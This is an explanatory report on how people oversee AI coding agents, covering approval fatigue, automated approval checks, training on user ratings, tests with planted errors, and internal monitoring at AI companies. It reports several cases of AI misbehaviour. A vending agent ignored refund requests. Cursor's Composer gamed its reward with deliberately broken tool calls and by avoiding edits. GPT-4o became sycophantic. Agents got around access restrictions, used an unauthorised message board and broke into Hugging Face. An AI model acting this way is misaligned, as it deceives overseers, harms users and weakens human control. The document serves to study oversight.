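Claude Opus 5, a recent model, showed the opposite of Claudius's generosity when it ran simulated vending businesses. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. Employees dealing with such an agent might learn to exaggerate their complaints or stop complaining. If they stopped, a manager who counted refund requests could wrongly conclude that they were satisfied.

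## Coding agents and the engineers who approve their actions

In the office shops, a person had to approve the agent's purchases, which stopped the sale of MacBooks for $5 each. Engineers who work with coding agents make many more approval decisions a day, and the care they take changes as they get used to the agent.

### How an agent asks for permission

A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's manual mode the agent stops before most actions that would change a file, run a command or reach the network. The programmer sees the proposed action and approves it, rejects it, or tells the agent not to ask again about actions of that kind.

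Reviewing the code afterwards may be too late to prevent harm. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any sign in the finished code. With auto-approve on, the agent no longer stops for approval. The programmer can still interrupt it or check the code later, but nothing draws their attention to a particular action before it happens.

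Even a programmer who reads every request may not know what they are agreeing to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that requests show a command but not its effects on files. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it allows whatever code the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports that the paper analyses. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a request that gave too little information. (A few reports belong to both groups.)

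Frequent requests also produce approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee said that careful approval defeats the purpose of working faster when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

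A programmer who is tired late in the day may click "don't ask again" and grant a permission they would have refused in the morning. The agent can keep that permission after the session ends. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026 followed whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's own product. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, which other companies use to build on its models, but the researchers could not link these calls into sessions. To protect users' privacy, they did not read the underlying conversations, so they could not check Claude's classifications against them.

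The study measured turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic observed no jumps in turn length when it released new models, and inferred that better models were not the only cause of the increase. Users may also have been trusting the agent more or giving it more ambitious tasks.

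Experienced users auto-approved the agent's actions about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. At Anthropic, staff interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

The rise in interruptions and the fall in interventions are compatible. The public figures compare interruptions per turn among users with different amounts of experience. The internal figures track interventions per session at one company over a period of months, during which both the staff and the models changed.

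### Better-aimed supervision or less of it

Anthropic interprets the public data as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. If so, experienced users now save their attention for the moments that need it instead of checking harmless commands.

But interruptions per turn can rise without anyone paying more attention. A programmer who interrupts once in every 100 actions will interrupt about 5% of turns if the agent takes five actions per turn, and about 9% if it takes nine. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that differences of this size are realistic. In about 400,000 sessions, each prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed an expert. Expertise at a task is different from long use of Claude Code, so the comparison is rough. Still, if turns lengthened from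 five actions to 12 with experience, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would mean that interruptions per action had fallen by a quarter.

Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In the autonomy study, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. They interrupted in another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone.

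The API data give some support to the less favourable interpretation. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. It also found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

Independent evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% of their respondents interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Both results fit Anthropic's interpretation. However, in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such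 as restricting the agent's access. Only 20% of all respondents in that survey logged or audited what their agents did.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. Telling staff about past accidents will therefore probably not improve approvals much. However, all these answers are self-reported, and the researchers discarded almost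 two thirds of the submissions, many because people had completed the survey implausibly fast.

Deciding between the two interpretations requires knowing which of the agent's actions were mistakes, including those that nobody stopped. If experienced users are aiming their supervision better, they should interrupt mostly when the agent is going wrong and catch at least as large a share of its harmful actions as they did when they were new. If they are supervising less, that share should fall, even while interruptions rise. Session logs contain all the interruptions but only some of the mistakes, because others are discovered weeks later, when a program fails or a colleague has to undo a change. The comparison should also follow the same people on tasks of similar difficulty because, as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder work, which would require more input from them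 anyway.

The internal figures are the best evidence for the favourable interpretation, since staff intervened less and the agent succeeded more. But Claude judged whether the agent had succeeded, and an agent can complete its task and still do damage elsewhere, for example by deleting a file another team needed.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Programmers can only stop mistakes they recognise. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) examined whether its employees were keeping the skills needed to recognise them. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code sessions from February and August that year.

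Employees said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to it, so most use still involved some supervision. But in the transcripts, the longest run of tool calls without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 in six months, and the number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

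Some employees worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the same coding skills that may fade when Claude does the coding. An engineer who tracks down a fault by hand also reads code unrelated to it, and learns how the system works. When Claude goes straight to the fault, the engineer doesn't learn this. A security engineer recalled that Claude once made a proposal that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only someone experienced would have spotted. One senior engineer was less worried because they already knew what a good answer looked like, but thought that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep learning.

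Some engineers occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay in practice, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. Others saw no need. One admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary, and another doubted that programming would ever return to the way it was. The study did not test anyone's skills, so it shows that staff disagree about the danger of losing them but not how large that danger is.

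Employees had also begun to ask Claude first when they had questions they used to take to colleagues. One estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team had not changed, and some were glad to stop taking up colleagues' time. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster.

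Anthropic warns that the responses were not anonymous, that all participants were assessing their own employer's product, and that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Because staff had some reason to sound positive, the worries they expressed are a little more credible.

### More code to review

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company made these measurements itself, and the amount of code is a poor guide to its value, but it does indicate how much there is to review. An engineer who spent as long on review as in 2024 would have an eighth as much time for each line.

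Engineers who write less code can spend more time reading it, but that may not be enough. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that some people already feel human review is becoming a bottleneck, and that Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read all proposed code changes. Project Vend, where one Claude agent supervised another with poor results, suggests some caution about relying on such a reviewer.

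In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions about what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Permission requests mostly concern execution, so people have to judge choices that they have largely left to the agent.

### A new default

In August 2026, Anthropic handed most of these judgements to a second AI model. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions, but users can switch back and administrators can turn the mode off.

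Anthropic's main argument was that people were no longer reading the requests. Users approved 97% of them, up from 93% in the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are harmless, though, so a careful reader would approve most of them too. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so they have more reasons to refuse a plan than a single command.

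By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the system bypassed. Without an automated check, these users would often have had no check at all.

To measure scrutiny directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate did not change.

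Approval fatigue would explain the decline over a session, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The 13.6% is probably too low for engineers at work. The testers were in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, and an engineer who could lose a year's work to a command has more reason to read it. Still, the result shows that a reviewer can miss a danger that is plainly visible in the request.

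Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. The figures also rely on an AI model's grading of the harm.

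The automated check did worse in an earlier Anthropic test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic carried out or commissioned all of these tests, and it benefits if customers let the agent run for longer. It brought in outside firms for some of the work. One of them, Apollo Research, ran simulated attacks that got past the check 12% of the time at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human reviewers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of commercial agents, finds that users' only alternative to approving actions themselves is often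 an AI reviewer they can barely control.

The new default also changes how the February study's findings apply to current users. In that study, Anthropic called the agent's stops for clarification an important kind of oversight, but auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without them. If a team's engineers intervene less after August 2026, the reason may be greater trust in the agent or just fewer questions from it.

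### The questions colleagues no longer hear

Session logs record what a programmer typed and what the agent did, but not whether the programmer was watching during a 45-minute agent turn. The logs also end too early to show whether anyone used the code, a limit that Anthropic acknowledges in its study of 400,000 sessions.

Conversations that colleagues no longer have are even harder to detect. Suppose a junior engineer asks Claude why a payment program stores each amount twice. The log will contain the question and perhaps a good answer, but no sign that a year ago an engineer with this question would have asked a colleague. That colleague might have added that the design was about to change, or noticed that three people had now been confused by the same thing.

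Other software teams describe similar losses. Participants in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (2026) reported weaker mentoring and fewer questions between colleagues. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) warns that undocumented knowledge may collect in private AI histories instead of spreading through the team. It suggests that AI assistants could prompt developers to share useful solutions with colleagues.

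Counting the questions in the agent's logs would not show how many conversations with colleagues they had replaced, because people may also ask more questions when answers are easy to get. The Anthropic employee who took 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude also said they now asked far more questions. An engineer who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week might still do so while asking Claude another forty. Another engineer might also ask Claude forty but no longer ask colleagues any, and the two engineers' session logs could look the same.

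## Approvals as training data, and a proposal to test the people who approve

An engineer who approves an agent's action decides what happens next on one computer. If the company that built the model also collects approvals as a sign of what users want, those approvals can change how the next version behaves for everyone. OpenAI has described a case in which ratings helped change a model this way, although the ratings came from customers, not staff supervising an agent.

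### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic: it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

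OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

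OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and did not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. These people were rating answers to their own questions, not checking the model's work for an employer. OpenAI does not suggest that they were tired, so the case is evidence about ratings in general, not about fatigue.

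OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The new model generally did well in automated tests on fixed sets of questions. In an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to two versions, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call.

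The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem, because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure, and training had already pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. A company that trains an agent on staff approvals and judges the result by its approval rate would make the same mistake. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

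### Training on what developers accept

Programming tools are a closer parallel to the workplace because many people use them at work. GitHub originally optimised Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how much of the accepted code stays in the final program. When GitHub changed the reward, an early version of its reinforcement learning produced long suggestions with too many comments.

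Cursor, another maker of programming software, also learns from its users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training a suggestion tool on what people accept and reject. The tool handled over 400 million requests a day at the time. Cursor now applies a similar method to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, retrains the agent and tests the result. A programmer's reactions could therefore help to change the agent the same day, whereas feedback from staff often takes months to affect a model.

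In an A/B test, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But Composer also learned ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed from its monitoring that the agent was making fewer edits, and corrected the reward.

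A customer's engineering team would have had trouble explaining that change, because the cause was the vendor's reward formula, which does not appear in the customer's logs. The team might have thought the agent was asking more questions because it had become more cautious or because its users were giving vaguer instructions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that an agent learning from real users has a harder time getting away with cheating, because users are trying to get something done and will object. This applies to faults that users notice, but they usually respond to Composer's edits within an hour, so a fault that emerges a week later may already have earned the agent a reward. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A team's careless approvals could then influence that team's own agent, without the approvals of thousands of other customers to dilute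 them.

### From tired reviewers to a changed agent

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers' fatigue could affect training through these channels. A tired reviewer may approve an agent's plan if the explanation reads fluently, even when an alert reviewer would examine the plan and might withhold approval. If developers count all approvals as successes, whether or not the reviewer was alert, training can favour confident summaries, fewer interruptions and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then have less reason to look closely, which makes their later approvals an even poorer guide to quality.

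This can happen without the developers intending it, if they measure approval when they want correct work that someone has checked. Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it. The argument here adds that the supervisor's decline may also change the machine. Mitchell and colleagues rightly call the feedback loop "potential", since only some of its links are supported by evidence.

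Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that reviewers become less careful during long sessions. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. The posts from OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor confirm that companies train models on users' reactions.

Experiments also suggest that training on human approval can make errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements. People approved more of the models' output after this training, but the output was not necessarily more correct. Their error rate when evaluating programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they were more likely to accept a wrong answer as right. Training with a better reward signal improved correctness, and the resulting model misled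 people much less often. The problem therefore seems to come from flaws in the feedback rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Nobody has shown that reviewers' tiredness, as distinct from ordinary human error, affects a model trained on their approvals. It might only add random mistakes, which would largely cancel out over many approvals. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the mistakes would not cancel out if strain pushed many raters in the same direction, because training fits the average judgement across all the states raters were in, and that average would move too.

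In an invented example, alert reviewers prefer a detailed plan to a vague one 60% of the time, and tired reviewers only 35% of the time. If each group makes half of the judgements, reviewers prefer the detailed plan 47.5% of the time overall. Training on these judgements would slightly favour the vague plan, and collecting a million more in the same proportions would not correct this.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on stress and distress. They propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no results. A direct test would require records of raters' workload, breaks and time on the task, which the available datasets usually lack. The last step in the loop, in which the retrained agent makes its reviewers even more careless, is also still a conjecture. Developers increasingly use AI systems to give feedback too. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason not to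 count on human feedback to correct models, but AI feedback would also reduce the direct influence of tired people on training.

They also raise the possibility that an agent could learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect and hide problems among them. Researchers have observed agents fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not open, but this does not show that agents time the concealment to suit a particular reviewer's attention.

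### How the approval rate hides a decline

If the loop does operate, the approval rate may not reveal it. The calculation below, which is not in Mitchell and colleagues' paper, uses the same reasoning as the example of the insurer's overruled claims. If *d* is the defect rate, *s* is the reviewers' scrutiny and reviewers never reject sound work, then:

approval rate = 1 − *d* × *s*

Here are two invented teams that each review 1,000 outputs:

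| | Careful team | Tired team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect rate | 4% | 10% |
| Scrutiny | 80% | 32% |
| Outputs rejected | 32 | 32 |
| Approval rate | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Defects that pass | 8 (0.8%) | 68 (6.8%) |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | about 40 | about 16 |

Both teams approve 96.8% of the outputs, but the tired team lets through more than eight times as many defects. The two columns could also describe one team before and after a decline in which the agent became worse and the reviewers less careful. A manager tracking approvals would see no change.

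The last row shows how an employer could tell the difference. A planted error, which Mitchell and colleagues call a canary, is a mistake that someone puts into an agent's output to test whether the reviewer catches it. With 50 planted errors, chance would rarely move either team's result by more than about six or seven, so the teams would be easy to tell apart.

The employer can then estimate the agent's defect rate by dividing the share of outputs a team rejects by that team's scrutiny. For the careful team, 3.2% divided by 0.8 gives 4%, and for the tired team, 3.2% divided by 0.32 gives 10%. The second estimate is rough because a team that catches 16 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a scrutiny from about 21% to 46%, which puts the agent's defect rate between about 7% and 15%.

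Real reviewers sometimes reject sound work. If the careful team wrongly rejected 1% of it, total rejections would rise from 3.2% to about 4.2%, and the same division would give a defect rate of 5.2% instead of 4%. The employer can correct for this by having someone check a sample of the rejected outputs.

Giving some outputs to two reviewers is another way to separate the agent's performance from the reviewers' habits. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses scores that human trainers gave an agent. Differences between fortnightly batches explained only 1.4% of the variation in one overall score, but this rose to 16.2% when the analysis also accounted for who did the scoring. The paper recommends sending part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch. It warns that an organisation whose raters never assess the same work "cannot separate its raters from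 its agent". However, two equally tired reviewers may both approve the same defect, so this method is better at finding differences between colleagues than a decline they share.

### What airports know about planted errors

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for years. Screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use software that adds images of weapons to some of the X-rays, then shows screeners whether they caught them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these projected threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

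Planted threats train screeners as well as test them, because they make threats more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack. This is useful for safety but complicates the measurement. If the careful team in the table received 50 planted errors among its 1,000 outputs, it would see more than twice as many errors as usual. Its reviewers might become more alert, and the test would then overstate how careful they are in an ordinary week.

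The fakes also have to be convincing, because a screener who learns to spot their flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the projected images, and 34% appeared to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This figure probably overstates how often screeners recognise fakes at work, since the participants knew that every image was fake and had time to look for flaws. Threats projected into bags looked realistic much more often than those projected among loose items in a tray. An office might likewise do better to change one figure in a complicated real case than to invent a simple case.

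Writing good planted errors is difficult even for researchers. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested 12 experts who reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The researchers discarded eight of the 34 changed scores as invalid, for example because the experts had no clear consensus on the right answer.

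For the remaining 26, the experts' detection score was 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that if one planted score and one correct score were picked at random, the experts would agree less with the planted one about 77% of the time. They had already scored every video without the AI, which probably made the planted scores easier to notice. Someone who sees an agent's answer before forming an opinion may do worse. Dong and colleagues also left out errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so the test did not cover some of the defects that are hardest to catch.

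A missed planted error can also do real damage in an office, a problem that airports mostly avoid. If a claims handler approves a payment with a false amount, someone has to stop the money from leaving. Anthropic dealt with this in its experiment by making sure the dangerous commands would never run.

### Other signs of a tired reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues propose several measures that don't require false information, including review time. Reviewers may have stopped reading carefully if they spend less time on each case while the approval rate stays the same, or if they spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. But practice or a better agent can also shorten reviews.

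Another measure is how often reviewers override the agent. A decline over several months could mean that the agent has improved, but that is a less likely explanation for a decline between morning and afternoon if the same version handles similar cases all day. Comparing hours within a shift is therefore a better test of fatigue than comparing quarters, though it would miss a slow loss of skill.

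Mitchell and colleagues also propose two measures of their own. The first is whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. A claims handler who used to open the weather report before approving a large payment, but now relies on the agent's summary, may have stopped checking. For the second, more ambitious measure, a monitor would score each of the agent's outputs for length, confidence and how easy it is to skim, then check whether the scores change as the reviewer shows signs of tiring.

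Such a connection could have several causes. Long, dense outputs might tire the reviewer, or a tired reviewer might ask for shorter ones. Staff might also save simple cases for the end of the day. If training has changed the agent's style, the difference should appear between versions, so the monitor would have to record which version produced each output.

Some of the proposed tests are for the agent. An employer can ask it to summarise a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it admits that it cannot. Auditors can also compare the agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions. These tests help to identify whether the agent or the reviewer is failing, since even an attentive reviewer may miss a defect when relying on a false summary.

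### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors should get a break, a change of task or retraining. But a manager deciding on a bonus could use the same record that someone missed three errors on Tuesday afternoon. Staff might also reject such tests even if the law allows them.

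An employer that only wants to know whether review is working may not need individual scores. If ten people share 50 planted errors, the team's result is informative, but five errors each are too few to judge any one of them reliably. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time. Reporting only the team's result would protect individuals and lose almost no useful information, but the employer would not learn who needs a rest.

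The other danger is that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Reviewers who know their employer records review time can leave a case open while they do something else. If overrides count as a sign of diligence, they can reject a few harmless outputs. Planted errors are harder to game when they look real, but staff can still warn each other about them.

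Mitchell and colleagues say these trade-offs need more work, and they propose changing the job as well as monitoring it. They would remove targets for the volume of output, which discourage careful reading, and would not assign review to people who benefit when the agent's work is approved. These changes require no additional data about staff and could reasonably come first.

### Objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to assess, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for habits to settle. Their argument is persuasive about the difficulty of the task, but experienced users of Claude Code may have adapted in part by learning when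 to interrupt.

Others argue that better tools, with clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. However, a tired person has to read the explanation too, and may trust the agent more just because it gives one. Anthropic's results with its automated check suggest that a tool may help more by making some of the decisions itself. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, but only for properties that do not require judgement.

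The most optimistic objection is that training will eventually make agents so reliable that nobody needs to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated this and that current laws and safety frameworks still require oversight. Training that relies on human preferences also inherits the weaknesses of the people who express them. Mitchell and colleagues would accept approvals as training data only if developers audited them against an independent measure of how well people were reviewing.

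Employers would still need such audits if they replaced the human reviewers with AI ones. *Reliability of AI Agents* points out that AI judges also differ in strictness, and that their behaviour changes between versions. An employer that switches to an automated reviewer would therefore need to test it with planted errors too, and to repeat the test after every update.

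## Records of staff and agents inside AI companies

Besides planting errors to test reviewers at chosen moments, an employer can record everything its staff and agents do and search the records for problems. Anthropic plans to do this for its AI development work by 1 January 2027, and OpenAI already uses an AI model to read employees' sessions with its coding agents. Both efforts are mainly for security, but the records could also help show how staff and agents influence each other.

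### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety and security goals with target dates. One is to move toward an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development. The company aims to create comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities and to have AI analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

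Anthropic wants these records to help prevent theft or sabotage of its models and to ensure adherence to Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It also wants to know that no employee, outside attacker or other AI model has manipulated a model's training.

It helps to keep records of both people and agents because a harmful change to training code could come from an employee, from an agent following the employee's instructions, or from an agent that went beyond them. An investigator with only the employee's record or only the agent's would struggle to tell which.

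The goal was still open in the roadmap of 19 October 2026, with the same wording and deadline as in Anthropic's May version. It is absent from *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or substantially changed. The public summary does not define which activities are critical or how complete the records must be, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic has met the goal. The deadline could also move, since Anthropic finished one of its other goals early, postponed part of another by four and a half months and retired a third.

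Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so it expects to have the records in place by then.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks which model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, produced a given output. While developing it, the company began to digitally sign all the text its models generate internally. The signatures are meant to detect tampering, but they could also show whether the model had changed when an agent began to behave differently.

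Employees can raise concerns themselves. Anthropic describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its safety commitments. An engineer who thinks the team has stopped reading the agent's code would probably have to use the forum.

Comprehensive records could help identify people who use the anonymous reporting channel. If a report mentions a file that only two people have opened, anyone with access to the log can guess who wrote the report. Anthropic would need to restrict log searches that could identify reporters for the channel to remain useful.

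### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it monitors internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor in standard set-ups has access to the whole conversation, including the employee's messages, the developers' standing instructions, the agent's reasoning, and its tool calls with their results.

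The monitor uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to look for behaviour that seems to conflict with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. It reviews each session within 30 minutes after the session ends, classifies any problem by category and severity, and alerts the safety and security teams. Employees can also report incidents through internal channels.

Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts. That is fewer than one per 10,000 sessions and about seven a day, few enough for people to review properly. Many came from staff who were testing the agents. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as an agent pursuing a coherent secret plan.

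Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local set-ups. At this scale, that could still mean tens of thousands of sessions.

The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as others that nobody had reported. This is more reassuring the more reports there were, but IT Brief UK does not give the number. If there were ten, the monitor could still miss up to about 26% of such cases, at 95% confidence. With 100 reports, the upper limit would be about 3%.

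Employees can also report only what they notice, so this comparison reveals little about problems too subtle for either them or the monitor to catch. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. The monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several ways.

In one of the documented cases, staff influenced an agent without meaning to. The agent was refused access to something and tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI found that the wording of its own standing instructions had encouraged this and revised them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop. Someone who had seen only the agent's actions might have blamed the model alone and left the instructions unchanged.

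### What OpenAI changed after the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitors covered most internal use of coding agents and many training runs but were not running on these tests, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The alert did not stop the testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not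 know about the message board or understand its significance.

Employees' observations are useful even at a company with extensive automated monitoring, but they have to reach someone who can stop the work. OpenAI says it now has clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

The company has also added two kinds of monitoring since March. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first, which covers a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, this model sometimes went beyond its instructions. For example, it published results on GitHub after being told to post them only on Slack. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole session, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result.

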